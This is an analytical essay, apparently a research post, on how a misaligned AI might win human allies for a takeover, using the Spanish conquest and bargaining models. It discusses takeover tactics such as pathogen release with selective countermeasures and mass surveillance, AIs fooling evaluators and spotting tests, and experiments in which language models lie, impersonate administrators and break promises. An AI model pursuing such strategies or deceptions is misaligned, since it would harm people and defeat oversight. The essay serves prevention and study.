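Shulman thought the AI might keep its word mainly because treating its allies well would require little sacrifice. Mohseni agrees that economic growth could make the sacrifice small, but replies that an AI with no concern for people would still have no reason to make it. If the AI has some concern, the size of the sacrifice matters a great deal. Let c be what a fully independent AI gives up by keeping people at their old standard of living, and b what they gain from it. The AI will do this only if it gives human welfare a weight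 of at least c/(c + b), on a scale from 0 to 1. If c is nine times b, the weight has to be at least 0.9. If c is a hundredth of b, the minimum is about 0.01. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but Shulman's point is a reason for hope if the AI has even slight goodwill, though not if it has none or if its goals are so open-ended that it always has a valuable use for the resources people need.

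An ally would also have to worry about the AI's successors. Mohseni shows that if AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, those that leave people nothing will displace more generous ones, unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the generous ones give away. A binding arrangement might solve both problems, but it would have to constrain an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such arrangements while people still have leverage, which for an ally means before it delivers the server farms.

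### Joint refusal and counter-offers

Since nobody can do much to make the AI's promise binding later, prevention has to change what a state expects if it refuses. One way is to lower q, the chance that at least one other state accepts. As Shulman told Patel, the major powers share an interest in stopping AI from overthrowing every government. In the example with ten other states, if each is 5% likely to accept instead of 10%, q falls from 0.65 to 0.40 and the threshold for trust rises to 0.85. Below about 3% each, even a state that fully trusted the AI would refuse. Joint refusal can therefore work without being perfect, although upfront benefits weaken it. With those included, a state that fully trusted the AI would accept at any q above zero.

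A declaration of solidarity among factions may not achieve much. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports an experiment in which a seller tried to keep out a competitor by signing enough buyers to exclusive contracts. The buyers would have done best by all refusing. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, non-binding talks between the buyers beforehand weakened its position. But when the buyers could talk and the seller could offer each of them different terms, as an AI certainly could with factions, exclusion became more common. Sellers also made divide-and-conquer offers more often when the buyers could talk.

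A misaligned AI might have more trouble if it had to make its offers in secret. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, show that the divide-and-conquer strategy fails when buyers cannot see one another's offers, given certain assumptions about what they then believe. If governments told each other about every approach from the AI, they could catch a defector more easily, but they could also confirm the AI's claim that others were about to sign. Sharing this information probably still makes sense, provided the governments have already agreed how to respond to a defector.

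Penalizing states that accept the deal would make joint refusal more credible. A penalty worth 30 raises the threshold at q = 0.9 from 0.35 to about 0.73. Goldstein suggests that the international community could commit to intervening against an AI revolution in a weak state, and a similar commitment could cover a state that partners with an AI. By Fearon's logic, the threat would be fairly believable at first, because states that expect a rapid shift in power have good reason to act before it happens. It would become much less believable once the partners are too well armed to attack, or if the AI can already threaten mass harm.

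The leading states could also improve what a state gets if it refuses the deal and someone else accepts. Suppose they guarantee it 50 instead of 20. At q = 0.9 the threshold rises to about 0.69, but it is 0.52 if the state thinks the guarantee has only an even chance of being honoured. The leading states would therefore do better to hand over as much as possible in advance. Fearon notes that rising powers sometimes reduced the danger of preventive war by letting others make compensating gains, which transferred some of the sources of strength. A share in the control of chip production might work in the same way. The leading states would find it harder to take back than a promise of access, and the lagging state would have something they still needed.

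## How far does the comparison with the conquest hold for AI?

The bargaining argument could be made without the conquest, but the conquest is the best evidence that factions accept such deals in practice. The strength of that evidence depends on whether an AI's position would resemble Cortés's in the ways that mattered.

### Disease

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo's 2020 comparison, arguing that epidemics, rather than technology or cunning, explain the conquests in the Americas. Old World diseases killed most of the population, while the Spaniards were largely immune. Barnett pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Incas. Africans were already immune to the same diseases. If he is right, people worried about AI should study engineered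 pandemics rather than how the conquistadors made alliances.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He also argued that allies mattered more than numbers. The peoples of Mexico outnumbered Cortés so heavily that even a tenth of them would have been far too many for him to fight alone, and the epidemic struck both sides, because most of his army was indigenous too. Barnett answered that losing nine-tenths of its people could leave a society with less than a tenth of its strength, since its chain of command might collapse. Kokotajlo then limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories of the conquests.

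The chronology supports Kokotajlo on the alliances. Tlaxcala joined Cortés in September 1519, about a year before the epidemic. By the time it struck, Cortés had seized Moctezuma, lost Tenochtitlan and renewed the alliance. Disease therefore can't explain why Tlaxcala chose him, though it probably helps explain why he won. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had rejected the Spaniards, within months of his accession. The historian Matthew Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes, and thinks the expeditions would very likely have failed if any one had been missing. Alliances were necessary in Mexico, but they may not have been enough. The Indian Ocean case is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Albuquerque mostly captured ports and had ships that local navies could rarely match.

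An AI could not count on a lucky epidemic, but Shulman suggested to Patel that an AI might release a pathogen after developing countermeasures, so that those who surrendered would live while everyone else died. This would be more useful for holding a coalition together than smallpox, which killed Cortés's ally Maxixcatzin as well as his enemies.

### Fewer, stronger allies

Cortés needed tens of thousands of warriors because his weapons gave him only a local advantage. Shulman argued that an AI would need fewer allies if it could make each of them stronger. His example was the two American wars in Iraq. He recalled a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in the initial invasions, largely because American weapons hit their targets. Better software for aiming weapons and reading sensor data could help an ally before any new factories were built. He thought it might even locate the submarines and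 mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. Fearon is sceptical that it could locate them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports his view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them.

Patel objected that the Taliban had beaten the United States with rifles several decades old, and that the Vietcong had done much the same. Shulman replied that insurgency was not the way to avoid an AI takeover. In both wars, he said, American forces could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress local, person-to-person violence within the ethical, legal and reputational limits they accepted. He expected an AI to be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing such violence, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones and would have enough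 cognitive labour to follow each person.

This is a good answer about territory that an AI already controls. It is less relevant to the earlier stage, when the AI has one or two partners and the rest of the world is still fighting back. It still matters to the partners, because they might not be able to revolt later, as the Kaqchikel did when Alvarado demanded too much gold.

Needing fewer allies also makes them easier to find. If one mid-sized state is enough, an AI can approach dozens and work with whichever accepts, whereas Cortés would have struggled to replace Tlaxcala. But an ally the AI could easily have done without has little to bargain with later. By contrast, many of Cortés's allies went home after the defeat of June 1521, but he welcomed them back because he could not take Tenochtitlan without them.

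### Labour, tribute and the Crown

Patel suggested another difference. Colonizers usually spare a population because much of a region's value is its people, but an AI might not have that reason. Shulman said that depends, and turned to what might deter AIs from fighting at all. Disunited AIs would have reason to avoid destructive wars with one another, much as a lion gains little by risking its life to remove one of many rivals. But a misaligned AI may not care whether any particular copy of it survives. If it had a "seed", a compact set of machines able to rebuild industry, it could use weapons of mass destruction against everyone outside. Losing human workers would slow it only for a while. Shulman said the main limit is that such a seed would have to be very large with current technology, or else need technology the AI had yet to develop.

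The Spaniards faced two constraints that a misaligned AI may not. They wanted labour and tribute, so an encomienda without people was worth nothing, and every epidemic cost the colonists income. They also answered to a Crown that heard petitions and had its own reasons for keeping the Tlaxcalan nobility loyal. These constraints explain much of what went comparatively well for Tlaxcala. An AI with enough robots may not need human labour, and its human allies may have no higher authority to petition.

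In this respect the comparison is seriously misleading, because it makes the deal look too safe. Unless the AI has some goodwill of its own, a human ally should expect to fare worse than Tlaxcala did.

### Early weakness

Cortés was weak at first too. If Hassig is right, Tlaxcala could have destroyed him in 1519, and it had another chance in July 1520. An AI's early weakness therefore fits the precedent, but Cortés could march away from a hostile town, while an AI needs a great deal of hardware that is hard to hide.

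Shulman and Patel discussed how much hardware an AI would need. The leading chips of 2023 had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding a model with 80 terabytes of weights would take between 500 and 1,000 of them. An AI could move some of its abilities into smaller models and spread them around, and it could eventually design more suitable chips. Shulman therefore called the dependence on such hardware a relative weakness that matters most early on. He thought the concentrated chip supply chain would protect people mainly by giving governments something to regulate beforehand.

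Shulman put more weight on how hard it is for AIs to conspire while people still train them. Training adjusts a model towards whatever its evaluators rate most highly. If the evaluators ask for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion, even a model that would secretly aid one has to write a good plan. They can also stage fake opportunities to rebel, and reward a model for exposing evidence of a plot. Shulman said no human coup or conspiracy had ever faced this, and it was one reason he did not put the chance of takeover higher.

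The argument makes takeover less likely, but it offers little protection once an AI can propose the deal. By then the AI controls its servers and no longer has to please an evaluator. The traps may also work less well than Shulman hoped in 2023. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can now often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

### Advance warning

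Tlaxcala could not have known what Spain would become in Mexico, but governments have had a description of the AI's offer since at least 2016. That year Lukas Gloor wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that a superintelligent AI could send its source code to other countries' governments, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world.

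Leaders have also begun to talk about losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*). He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If the Chinese leadership shares that fear, it has a strong reason to refuse deals with a misaligned AI and to want others to refuse them too.

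Against this, Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a US commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. They doubt that China is racing, at least in public, and point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. But they think China may feel forced to race if it comes to believe American claims that a race is under way. A government can want humans to stay in control and still fear that its rival would secretly accept the AI's offer.

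The later conquests are also discouraging, because the Kaqchikel joined Alvarado even though they knew what the Spaniards had done to the Aztec Empire. They could not have seen how Spain would treat its allies over the following decades, so they had less warning than governments have now. Still, a general warning may not deter a faction that fears its neighbour more than the AI, and it would help even less if the AI posed as a human group, as Patel suggested it might.

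### What would a lagging power gain now?

Shulman's "enormous carrot" requires a large gap between the leaders in AI and everyone else, but the gap in publicly available AI is small. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military. A lagging power can download these models without making a deal with anyone. If an AI could offer only what the best public models can do, a deal would give a ruler those capabilities just a few months sooner, and no sensible ruler would risk his country for that.

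A misaligned AI that escaped from a leading company might have much more to offer. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't tell how many months ahead those models are. Shulman's scenario also takes place while AI is rapidly improving AI, when a three-month lead could mean far more than it does today.

A narrow gap makes the AI's offer less valuable, but it could also make governments more reckless. Shulman told Patel that a country one or two years ahead would have room to hold back from building dangerous robot armies, but that countries might take the risk once the race became close.

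The states that would gain most from a deal with an AI may have the least to offer it. An AI would ask for server farms, and a poor, isolated state such as North Korea has few advanced chips to put in them. China could supply far more, but its own laboratories already make the best open-weight models, so it needs the AI's help less. An AI therefore could not simply go to the most desperate government, though it might start with a poor partner and help it steal or build what it lacks.

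### Experiments with language models

No experiment has put an offer like Shulman's to a government, but several since 2025 have tested parts of the scenario. The strongest evidence concerns persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people's views on British policy 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

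The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing much more and much faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. Its effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The experiment didn't include negotiators or politicians, and a cabinet considering an alliance would presumably take its time and ask its own advisers. The results support Shulman's assumption that AI can beat skilled human persuaders, but also his caution that persuasion isn't "a magic weapon".

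People may also treat a partner differently because they know it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a game in groups of three. Any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although people made every decision. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms rather than because they were left out. They still joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human. An AI with valuable technology could accept worse terms and still benefit. But the players were Americans bargaining over small bonuses, and their partners posed no threat to their government.

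Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate freely and then move their armies at the same time. In one test every other power was hostile to Turkey, and the model playing Turkey had a single round of talks to win them over. Lying worked 11% of the time, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved very little. Posing as an administrator and issuing a command worked 31% of the time. But all the targets were copies of one small model, and a foreign ministry would be harder to fool.

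The researchers also tracked promises in ordinary games. Four models broke an average of 35% to 51% of their promises, as judged by another language model. Some of these may have been mistakes, since the judge counted failures to act. Relations with other players usually worsened as a player's army grew, which weakens the idea of a newcomer as a focal point. Cortés looked small beside the Mexica, but an AI whose power was visibly growing might unite the other factions against it.

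*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on how much games between AIs reveal about dealings with people. Coalitions have also received less attention than two-player games, according to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), which reports 2,400 trials of models forming groups.

The most worrying result for a potential ally comes from a two-player game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action. The action matched the announcement about 70% of the time overall. Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Anyone who had judged it by its early behaviour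 would have trusted it too much. A government that accepted some technology upfront as proof of an AI's good faith could make the same mistake. But these models were playing enemies in a contest with one winner, and they might have behaved differently towards a partner they still needed.
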